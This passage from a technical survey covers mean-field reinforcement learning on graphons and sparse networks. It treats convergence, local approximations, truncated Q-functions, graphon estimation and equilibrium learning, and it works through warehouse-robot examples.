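If we divide influence by n, as Hu and colleagues do, this limit is correct but useless, because the combined effect of ten neighbours shrinks to zero as n grows. If each agent instead responds to the average of its ten neighbours, their effect doesn't shrink, and the limit leaves it out.

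Sparse networks also lose the averaging that makes a mean field predictable. If 30 per cent of agents are at work, independently of one another, the share at work among an agent's ten neighbours has a standard deviation of 0.145, however large n is.

### Rescaling by the density

Between these extremes are networks where the number of neighbours grows, but more slowly than n. *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2022) divides the step graphon by the network's edge density ρₙ, the share of possible links that exist. The rescaled graphon can have a nonzero limit W, which may exceed 1 or even be unbounded, as in W(x, y) = (1 − a)²(xy)^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, where agents with labels near 0 are hubs. The sum over an agent's neighbours is divided by nρₙ instead of n, so the neighbours' influence doesn't fade as n grows.

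The population's distribution provably converges to the limit's, at a rate of 1/√n if the rescaled graphons converge that fast. With random links, they don't converge that fast. Suppose every agent has about d random links, so that the limit is the constant 1. Put a random half of the agents in a group T, and let S be the agents with more than half their neighbours in T. The rescaled density of links between S and T exceeds what the constant predicts by about 0.2/√d, so the cut norm of the difference is at least that large. With 10,000 agents and 100 links each, the error therefore depends on the number of links per agent rather than the number of agents. With ten links each, the distance never falls below about 0.06, however many agents there are, and rescaling fails. The theory therefore applies only if the average number of neighbours goes to infinity.

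Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2024), in *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs*, relax this with graphexes, which are graphons whose labels run from 0 to infinity. Agents with small labels form a densely connected core, where neighbourhood distributions become deterministic. The others form a periphery. Each has finitely many neighbours, nearly all in the core, and its neighbourhood stays random. This suits a network with hubs, but the average number of neighbours must still grow without bound as the network grows. The method therefore doesn't cover a large grid of robots with four neighbours each, which also has no core.

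### Limits of what an agent sees nearby

Another notion of convergence, local weak convergence, is based on the network within ℓ links of a randomly chosen agent. The networks converge in this sense if, for every fixed ℓ, the distribution of this neighborhood approaches a limit as n grows. On an expanding grid, almost every robot is far from a wall, so the neighborhood is nearly always the same diamond of robots.

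Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025), in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, use this limit for cooperating agents. They group agents by number of neighbours and keep a separate distribution over states for each group. They prove that, for any fixed policy, these distributions and the reward converge as the network grows, but they don't give a rate. If one of finitely many policies is strictly best in the limit, the probability that it is also best in the finite network tends to 1 as the network grows.

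The exact limit is hard to compute, because after t steps an agent's state depends on everyone within t links. Fabian and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Agents with up to k\* neighbours keep their separate distributions, and all better-connected agents share one.
2. A random link leads to an agent with d neighbours with probability proportional to d times the share of such agents, because well-connected agents sit at the end of more links. Averaging the distributions with these weights gives one distribution G for a typical neighbour.
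3. An agent with d neighbours sees d independent draws from G.

The last step is the same calculation as for subsampling, except that d is the agent's actual number of neighbours. Hubs can't simply be dropped. In a network where the share of agents with d neighbours is proportional to d^(−2.5), only about 4 per cent of agents have more than five neighbours, but they account for about a third of the link ends.

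Independent draws ignore neighbours' shared past. Suppose the network consists of separate pairs, an infected agent always infects its partner within one step, and nobody recovers. If 10 per cent are infected at random, 19 per cent are infected after one step, and the epidemic stops there. The approximation in effect gives each agent a new partner at every step, so it predicts that 19, 34 and 57 per cent are infected after one, two and three steps, and eventually everyone is.

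On real networks the approximation did much better than this example suggests. Fabian and colleagues compared predicted and simulated populations on eight networks of about 14,000 to 3.2 million agents. The table gives the range across networks of the average total variation distance, in per cent:

| Problem | Rescaled graphon | Graphex | Local approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection with reinfection | 10.1–28.2 | 3.8–10.9 | 1.6–5.0 |
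| Infection with immunity | 4.9–10.0 | 1.0–4.6 | 0.6–2.6 |
| Matching a target mix of colours | 34.2–39.8 | 4.9–32.6 | 0.2–1.1 |
| Spreading a rumour | 9.7–22.6 | 2.7–9.0 | 1.7–5.0 |

A more detailed version, which tracks how neighbours' states change together, was usually somewhat more accurate on the two infection problems but too slow for the others. These figures measure only how well the methods predict a population. To control one, Fabian and colleagues trained a planner directly on synthetic networks of 167 to 1,598 agents. It beat independent PPO in all 16 comparisons, though by at most 0.05 in three of the four rumour tests.

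### Making the neighbourhood the state

The pair example is easy to solve if we record how many pairs have zero, one or two infected members. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Schmidt and Cui, 2026) generalises this approach. The planner's state is a distribution over neighbourhoods, including their links and the state of every agent in them. Under some continuity conditions, the best value for n agents converges to the best value in the limit, again without a convergence rate.

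Their central result is that with T − t steps left, the value depends only on neighbourhoods of radius T − t. The reasoning is simple if rewards, transitions and actions all depend only on an agent and its immediate neighbours. The last reward depends on states up to one link away. Those states depend on agents up to two links away one step earlier, and each further step back adds one link.

Schmidt and Cui also conclude that the optimal policy needs a radius of only T − t, but their proof assumes that agents act on their immediate neighbours, and the conclusion fails if agents may look further. Suppose 20 robots stand in a circle, one carries a lamp, and two steps remain. Each robot now chooses whether to be idle or working next, and at the last step earns 1 if its state differs from both neighbours' states. The best plan is for idle and working robots to alternate around the circle. Robots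 that see the whole circle can follow this plan by working if they are an even number of places from the lamp. With a radius of two, 15 of the 20 can't see the lamp and have no common reference point for coordinating.

The result holds when actions depend on immediate neighbours, but the state can be enormous. If each agent has three possible states and ten neighbours, and the network has no short loops, there are 198 possible neighbourhoods of radius one, counting only how many neighbours are in each state. For radius two there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and the planner has to track a distribution over them.

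Schmidt and Cui therefore use a graph neural network, in which each agent repeatedly combines its neighbours' numerical summaries with its own. After ℓ rounds, an agent's summary reflects everything within ℓ links of it. The planner averages the summaries and picks a rule, which every agent applies to its immediate surroundings.

They also bound the loss from using a radius ℓ shorter than the horizon. If no agent has more than D neighbours, and changing one agent's state shifts another's next-state probabilities by at most b, the bound is of order (bD²)^ℓ, provided bD² < 1. On a large grid of warehouse robots with up to four neighbours each, if changing one neighbour's state shifts a robot's chance of starting work by 0.2, bD² is 3.2 and the theorem doesn't apply. If agents respond to the average of their neighbours, b is proportional to 1/D, so bD² grows with D and the condition gets harder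 to meet. The proof also keeps other agents' actions fixed when their states change, although a policy that responds to neighbours would change those actions.

One of their experiments shows what information population shares leave out. Twenty separate triangles of agents contain five infected agents, either in five different triangles or in only four. Infection fills a triangle in one step, and a large penalty applies if too many triangles have several infected agents. Vaccination has a high cost and is worthwhile only in the scattered case. A planner that uses only overall shares and numbers of neighbours receives the same data in both cases and learned a compromise, while the graph network distinguished them. In a second test, on a 20-by-20 grid, letting agents react to infected neighbours reduced costs, but giving the planner neighbourhood information did not reduce them further.

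### Truncating the Q-function

Qu, Wierman and Li (2020), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning of Localized Policies for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, apply locality to Q-functions with an infinite horizon. In their model, each agent chooses its action based on its own state. Its reward depends on its own state and action, and its next state also depends on its neighbours' states. Each agent has a Q-function for its own rewards, which in principle depends on everyone's states and actions. They truncate it to the states and actions of agents within distance ℓ in the network.

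A change more than ℓ links away cannot reach the agent's state before step ℓ + 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the change therefore alters the Q-value by at most

R · (γ^(ℓ+1) + γ^(ℓ+2) + …) = R · γ^(ℓ+1)/(1 − γ).

To improve its policy, an agent needs only the truncated Q-functions of agents within the same radius, since its actions hardly affect the others. The method approaches a stationary point of the team's reward, up to an error of this order, but that point may not be the best policy.

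At γ = 0.95, discounting alone gives a weak bound. It is much stronger if influence fades at every link. Suppose all robots on a large grid always try to work, so that a robot's four neighbours together shift its next-state probabilities by at most 0.8. A distant change then affects the robot's state at step t with probability at most 0.8ᵗ, and 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 replaces γ in the formula. For R = 20:

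| Radius | Robots within it | Bound, discounting alone | Bound, fading influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 343 | 37 |
| 8 | 145 | 252 | 7 |
| 20 | 841 | 136 | 0.3 |

In the simulated warehouse, rewards also depend on neighbours, so a distant change affects a robot's reward one step earlier. Truncation makes the table's size independent of n, but the table can still be very large. With nine state-action pairs per robot, it has 59,049 entries at radius one and 2.5 trillion at radius two.

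### When sampling gains nothing

If an agent responds only to its immediate neighbours and has few of them, it can use all of their states. With ten equally important neighbours and three states, there are 66 possible histograms, and the table needs 594 entries. Using five random draws instead would cut the table to 189 entries but add a standard error of up to 0.22 to each state's share.

If the ten neighbours all have different weights, a histogram loses information, but listing their states gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or about 530,000 entries. Listing becomes impractical somewhere beyond a dozen neighbours. Counting equally weighted neighbours stays practical for much larger numbers, with 5,151 histograms for 100 neighbours, so the reason to sample becomes the effort of observing them. Weighted sampling is most useful for agents with many neighbours of unequal importance, and a dense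 graphon also describes this case well.

### Estimating an unknown graphon

Weighted sampling needs the graphon, and an operator may not have it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons*, estimate it without observing any links. A simulator runs the whole population L times and reveals the states, actions and rewards of k sampled agents. For a candidate graphon W, the distribution that agent i feels is approximately

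(1/(k − 1)) · Σ W(xᵢ, xⱼ) · (state of agent j), summed over the other sampled agents,

where xᵢ is agent i's label and each state counts as a distribution concentrated on it. The learner predicts every agent's next state and reward from its own state and action and this estimate. It then picks the graphon, transition function and reward function that together minimise the squared prediction error.

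If the labels are known and evenly spaced, the squared error exceeds that of the true model by at most order 1/(kL) + 1/√k, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the candidate functions. The 1/√k term remains however many runs the learner observes, because each run uses only k agents to approximate the whole population. Taking the square root, the typical prediction error shrinks only like k^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many agents.

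If the labels are unknown, the learner must also find the agents' order. With k agents and L runs, the bound becomes roughly 1/k + √(k/L), so the runs must far outnumber the agents. With 100 agents, it takes a million runs to make the second term as small as the first. The learner must also search over k! orders, which is about 87 billion for 14 agents, and Zhang and colleagues leave this computational problem open. Their simulations sampled 7 or 14 agents, and learning the graphon brought the strategies closer to equilibrium.

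A graphon that predicts the data well can still be wrong. Suppose the data come from agents that all start alike and follow the same rule. Under the two-community graphon with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the other agents then affect each agent exactly as they would under the constant graphon ½, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two. But they give different predictions when hall A is full of working robots and hall B is idle, as the earlier comparison showed. The data must therefore come from a population whose parts behave differently. The theorem also assumes that W changes gradually with the labels, which excludes block models, although one of the simulations uses one.

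### Fresh links at every step

In *Reinforcement Learning for SBM Graphon Games with Re-Sampling*, Huo, Peralta and colleagues (2023) avoid estimating the graphon. The agents belong to K known groups, and at every step the environment redraws all links from a stochastic block model, in which the probability of a link depends only on the two agents' groups. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. Each agent observes only the combined influence of its current neighbours, which on average equals the influence the graphon would give.

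Suppose two halls hold 50 robots each, links form with probability 0.9 within a hall and 0.1 between halls, and 15 robots in each hall are working. With the paper's scaling, the working share affecting a robot averages 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The links are redrawn at each step, so the error is independent from step to step, whereas with fixed links a robot with unusually many would keep them.

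The algorithm learns from one continuous run, without a simulator. It keeps one Q-function per group and lets the population settle between updates. Huo and colleagues prove that after about 1/ε² steps, the learned policies are within ε plus a term of order 1/√(size of the smallest group) of the equilibrium for infinitely many agents.

The proof assumes that the population settles by itself under every policy. The condition it uses for this implies that changing an agent's action always shifts its next-state probabilities by less than ½ in total variation distance. Warehouse robots violate this limit, because an idle robot's choice to idle or work fully determines whether it stays idle. The link probabilities also stay fixed as n grows, so the network is again dense.

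### What a wrong weight does to weighted sampling

Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues assume that each agent knows its weights exactly. If an agent samples neighbours using estimated weights, its sample converges to the wrong neighbourhood distribution. The error in the limit is at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated weights, and sampling more neighbours doesn't reduce it.

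Suppose a robot in hall A should make 90 per cent of its draws there but makes only 80 per cent. If everyone in A is working and everyone in B is idle, its estimate of the working share averages 0.8 instead of 0.9. The random error of k draws is √(0.8 × 0.2/k), which also falls to 0.1 at k = 16. With more draws, the wrong weights cause the larger error. If the reward's Lipschitz constant is 40, the largest that Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues allow in the warehouse, the wrong weights alone can shift a robot's Q-value by 40 × 0.1 × 20 = 80.

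Estimation errors can affect weakly connected agents the most, because normalising divides by an agent's total weight. If the estimates of W(x, y) for one agent are off by 0.05 on average, the distance between its true and estimated normalised weights is at most 0.05 divided by its average weight. This bound is 0.1 for an agent with an average weight of 0.5, and 0.5 for one with an average weight of 0.1. Overestimating all of an agent's weights by the same factor doesn't change its normalised weights, because the factor cancels.

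An estimate of zero for a real neighbour is worse, because the agent then never draws that neighbour and can't detect the mistake from its samples. Mixing in occasional uniform draws would give every neighbour a chance of being sampled, but would make the estimates noisier. Zhang and colleagues bound the errors in predictions rather than in W, so their theorem doesn't give the number of sampled agents needed to make the weights accurate enough for weighted sampling.

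## What changes when each agent pursues its own reward?

The methods in the last section for unknown graphons and for fresh links learn an equilibrium instead of a planner's optimum. An equilibrium is the natural solution if each robot belongs to a different firm and receives only its own reward, because nobody can then keep a robot idle to benefit the others.

### An equilibrium as a fixed point

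*Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) defines the solution through two maps. The best-response map takes a population flow μ (the state distribution of every label at every time step) and returns the best policy for each label. The population map takes a collection of policies π, one for each label, and returns the flow they produce. A graphon mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) in which π is a best response to μ, and μ is the flow that π produces.

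With the flow fixed, each agent's neighbourhood distribution is known at every future step, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process and its Q-table doesn't need histograms as inputs. With ten blocks of labels, 50 time steps, three states and three actions, the tables hold 4,500 entries in total.

In the one-step warehouse, idling gives a reward of 10 and working gives 20 × (1 − 5m), where m is now the share of robots working, weighted by how strongly they affect the robot in question. Suppose half the robots are in hall A and half in the roomier hall B, with weights of 1 within A, 0.5 within B and 0.2 between the halls. If shares a and b of the robots in the two halls work, m is 0.5a + 0.1b in A and 0.1a + 0.25b in B. Working and idling give the same reward when m is 0.1, so in equilibrium 13 per cent of the robots in A and 35 per cent of those in B work, compared with 10 per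 cent in both halls under a single mean field.

### Why best responses can cycle

For a fixed flow, Bellman updates still find the best response. But once everyone adopts it, the flow changes and the response may no longer be best. In mean-field control, the planner's state included the distribution, so the Bellman operator accounted for this change. In a game, the iteration from flow to best response to new flow must itself converge, and discounting doesn't ensure that it will. The agents also lack a shared reward that rises with every improvement, which ALTERNATING-MARL had.

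Suppose no robot is working in the one-step warehouse with a single hall. The reward for working is then 20, so every robot goes to work. That lowers the reward to its minimum of 8, so every robot idles, and the cycle repeats. The iteration never reaches the equilibrium, where 10 per cent of the robots work.

Cui and Koeppl show that the iteration converges if the product of the two maps' Lipschitz constants is less than 1. This condition is hard to satisfy with finitely many actions. If the learner always picks a deterministic best response, the response can only change by jumping from one policy to another, so its Lipschitz constant is finite only when the same policy is best against every flow.

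### Three ways to soften the response

**Entropy regularisation** rewards agents for acting randomly. It adds λ times the policy's entropy to the reward, so agents choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Small changes in the mean-field flow then cause only small changes in behaviour. Cui and Koeppl prove that their method converges with these policies if the temperature λ is high enough.

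A larger λ can make the iteration converge, but to a different equilibrium. In the one-step warehouse with λ = 0.5, the iteration still cycles, with between about 2 and 100 per cent of robots at work. With λ = 2 it settles at 27 per cent, where a robot would earn 0.54 more by always staying idle. The Lipschitz condition guarantees convergence only for λ above 25, where about 48 per cent work.

In **fictitious play**, agents respond to the average of all past populations. If nobody works in round 1, everybody works in round 2, and the average is 50 per cent. Everybody then idles until the average drops below 10 per cent in round 11, and works again in round 12. After t rounds the average is within 1/t of the equilibrium. The latest population still jumps between 0 and 100 per cent, so only the average is useful.

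**Mirror descent** changes the policy gradually instead of jumping to the best response. With step size η, the update is

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s)^(1 − λη) · exp(η · Qₜ(s, a)),

where Qₜ is the Q-function of the current policy against the current population. The exponent 1 − λη makes the influence of earlier updates fade. With λ = 0, η = 0.02 and half the robots at work, the share falls to 12 per cent in 50 steps. It then closes about 18 per cent of its remaining distance to the equilibrium at each step.

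### When crowding makes the equilibrium unique

Mirror descent works in this example because crowding lowers the reward. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games*, state the general condition, weak monotonicity. For any two populations with state-action distributions ρ and ρ′, and neighbourhood distributions g and g′, it requires

∫ Σ over s and a of (ρˣ(s, a) − ρ′ˣ(s, a)) · (r(s, a, gˣ) − r(s, a, g′ˣ)) dx ≤ 0.

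On average, then, rewards are lower where there are more agents. If the inequality is strict whenever the populations differ, the equilibrium is unique.

The equilibrium policy does at least as well as any other policy against the equilibrium population. Under monotonicity, it also does at least as well, averaged over labels, as the current policy against the population that the current policy produces. Small steps towards better actions therefore tend to move the current policy closer to the equilibrium.

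In the one-step warehouse, a penalty for crowding is enough for monotonicity when all agents face the same mean field, but not when their interactions follow a graphon. Suppose robots in two halls mostly get in the way of those in the other hall, with a weight of 0.1 within a hall and 1 between halls. If everyone in hall A works and everyone in hall B idles, robots in A face a working share of 0.05 and earn 15, while a robot in B would face 0.5 and earn only 8 by working. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, 18 per cent of the robots in each hall work. Every robot still earns less when it faces more crowding, but the integral above is positive for the two one-sided equilibria, so monotonicity fails.

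Zhang and colleagues also assume that transitions don't depend on the population, which excludes the simulated warehouse.

### How fast the methods converge

GMFG-PPO, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, combines all three remedies. In each of T iterations, it takes one mirror-descent step on the regularised game and moves a running average of the flow slightly towards the flow that the current policies produce. It also mixes in a little uniform randomness for exploration. The policy step size stays constant as T grows, while the weight on the new flow shrinks like T^(−2/3). Ignoring logarithms, the error is of order T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/5) for an earlier method that shrank both. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many iterations instead of 32.

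| Method | Main condition | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMFG-PPO, Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Round trip is a contraction | Average policy and flow | T^(−1/3) |
| Mirror descent, Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Strict monotonicity | Average policy | T^(−1/2) |
| Mirror descent, exact model | Monotonicity | Last policy | T^(−1) |
| Mirror descent, observed rewards only | Monotonicity | Last policy | T^(−1/4) |

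The last two rows come from Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game*. Their results are useful because an operator can deploy the final policy without storing and mixing the earlier ones. Every row concerns a regularised game, so the methods converge to that game's equilibrium, not the original game's.

The rates in the table are not directly comparable because they use different measures of error. The 2023 result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which behaves like a squared distance when two policies are close, so a divergence of order T^(−1/2) guarantees only an error of order T^(−1/4) in the probabilities themselves. GMFG-PPO's rate of T^(−1/3) is for the error in the probabilities.

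GMFG-PPO's contraction condition allows transitions to depend on the population, but it typically requires strong regularisation. If the learner must also estimate the graphon and the dynamics from k agents at known positions over L runs, the algorithm's bound gains terms of order k^(−1/4) and (kL)^(−1/8). Halving the second term takes 256 times as much data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2023 method on the beach bar problem, where agents want to be close to a bar but away from crowds. They measured exploitability, the average amount an agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Treating the population as a single mean field left large errors. Mirror descent without the fading exponent improved at first and then got worse, because outdated updates accumulated.

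### Back to finitely many agents

To apply a graphon equilibrium to a network of n agents, Cui and Koeppl give agent i the policy for label i/n. They prove that, for any ε and p above zero, at most a fraction p of the agents in a large enough network can gain more than ε by deviating. The proof assumes that the networks converge to the graphon in cut norm, that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, and that the policies jump at only finitely many labels.

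Some fraction of agents must be exempt from the equilibrium guarantee. Cutting all the links of ten agents in a network of 10,000 changes the cut norm by at most 0.002. But in the one-step warehouse, each of those ten robots then has no neighbours at work and could earn a reward of 20 by working. The equilibrium policy sends it to work only 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 11.

In an infection game, Cui and Koeppl found that well-connected agents take more precautions. They simulated networks of up to 100 agents, 10,000 times each, and the largest gap between any agent's average reward and its predicted limit shrank as the networks grew. These simulations test the predicted rewards but not whether agents could gain by deviating. Checking for such gains directly is intractable because a deviating agent's own state is not enough to predict what it will face next.

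Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, prove the same kind of guarantee, again for all but a small fraction of agents and without a rate. Their model is new in letting agents respond to one another's actions as well as states, with actions chosen from a continuous range. Traders who sell the same asset, for example, push down the price for one another.

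This creates a circular problem within each time step, because how much a trader sells depends on the price, which depends on how much everyone is selling. Amini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that traders respond to one another weakly enough for repeated adjustment to converge. They also assume that rewards are strongly concave in the action, so the best action is unique and changes smoothly.

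The required concavity grows with the horizon, the number of states, and how sharply transition probabilities curve as the action changes. Rewards must also stay within fixed bounds, so over long horizons the transitions must be almost linear in the action unless the range of actions is narrow. The guarantee for finite networks requires the graphon to be continuous, which excludes the community models that Cui and Koeppl allow. Amini and colleagues solve a portfolio-selling example numerically for three graphons.

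### How many agents a long game needs

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, ask how large n must be, with every agent affecting the others equally. Over H steps, they bound what an agent could gain by deviating from the mean-field equilibrium by a constant times

H² · (1 + L + … + L^(H−1))/√n,

where L is the stretching factor from the mean-field control bounds. As there, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon when L is above 1.

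They also construct a game in which exponential growth actually happens. Agents start evenly split between a left and a right side. Each chooses one of two actions, then moves to a side with a probability that depends steeply on how many agents are already there. An infinite population stays evenly split. With n agents, chance creates an imbalance of about 1/√n, which grows about fivefold every two steps until all agents are on one side.

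With 10,000 agents, the initial imbalance of 1 per cent takes about six steps to become large. With a million agents, it would take only about three steps longer. After this collapse, the mean-field policy keeps randomising evenly between the two actions and loses a fixed amount per step. The most an agent can gain by deviating therefore grows in proportion to H, unless n is at least of order 2^H.

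The finite game still has a simple solution, a different policy that is the same at every step. Under it, each agent can gain at most order (log n)/H per step on average by deviating. The mean-field limit does not yield this policy because the infinite population always stays evenly split.

With discounting, an agent's gain from deviating is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√n) if no step stretches distances between populations. At γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is 8,000. If steps can stretch distances, Yardim and colleagues construct games in which the gain is at least of order n^(−log₂(1/γ)), or n^(−0.074) at this discount factor. Halving this lower bound takes about 11,700 times as many agents. So the very slow rates in the earlier bounds for γL above 1 are not always due to loose proofs.

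### How hard equilibria are to compute

Continuity guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly. Yardim and colleagues prove that computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two time steps and transitions that don't depend on the population. Problems in PPAD, such as finding an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, always have a solution, but computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves all of them.

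One proof turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the agents act as the row player and half as the column player. Each agent first moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies, then earns that strategy's average payoff against the other half of the population. When the mean-field game is at equilibrium, the shares of agents choosing each strategy form an equilibrium of the original game. The rewards are linear in the population. The proof covers only algorithms that must remain fast even at very high accuracy.

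In games whose solution requires a single unchanging population distribution, even finding a distribution that stays constant under one given policy is PPAD-complete if agents' transitions depend on the population.

These results concern games with many states and have little bearing on a warehouse with three, where a fine grid search may be enough. They show that replacing n agents with a distribution doesn't remove the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, and that a fast general method needs some further condition, such as monotonicity or contraction.

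### Agents that are almost alike

A graphon describes unequal influence, but real agents may also differ slightly in their rewards and dynamics. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2024) averages a finite game over all ways of swapping its players, extends the resulting symmetric game to infinitely many agents, and uses the infinite game's equilibrium in the original game. The bound on what agents could gain by deviating includes terms for how much swapping players changes the rewards and dynamics.

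Suppose half the robots get a reward of 10.2 for idling and the other half get 9.8. In the averaged game, every robot gets 10 for idling, and each works with probability 0.1. A robot that gets 9.8 for idling then averages 9.82, but could get 10 by always working. This possible gain of 0.18 doesn't shrink as the fleet grows, unlike the error from random variation.

Yardim and He also show that agents can learn from runs of the actual n-agent game, without first building a mean-field model. For certain monotone games, the number of samples needed to come within ε of an equilibrium, apart from the error due to averaging, grows like 1/ε⁶.

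### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Best responses are much simpler when dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic. Suppose an agent at position x chooses a move a to minimize a² + (x + a − z)², where z is the weighted sum of the other agents' final positions. Its best move is a = −x/2 + z/2. The slope in x is −½ for every agent, and only the intercept z/2 depends on the agent's label.

Plank and Zhang (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games*, use this structure over a finite horizon. Their policies share one slope function across the whole population and have a separate intercept function for each label. The algorithm alternates between taking gradient steps on the policies with the population held fixed and updating the population. They prove that the gradient steps converge to the best response, with the error shrinking by a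 constant factor at each step, and that the whole procedure converges to the equilibrium.

In the one-step example, if agents respond to an estimate of z that is off by some amount, their final positions are off by half that amount. The weights never add up to more than 1, so each pass of the outer loop at least halves the error in the estimate. The best response changes smoothly here, and the iteration converges without regularisation or averaging.
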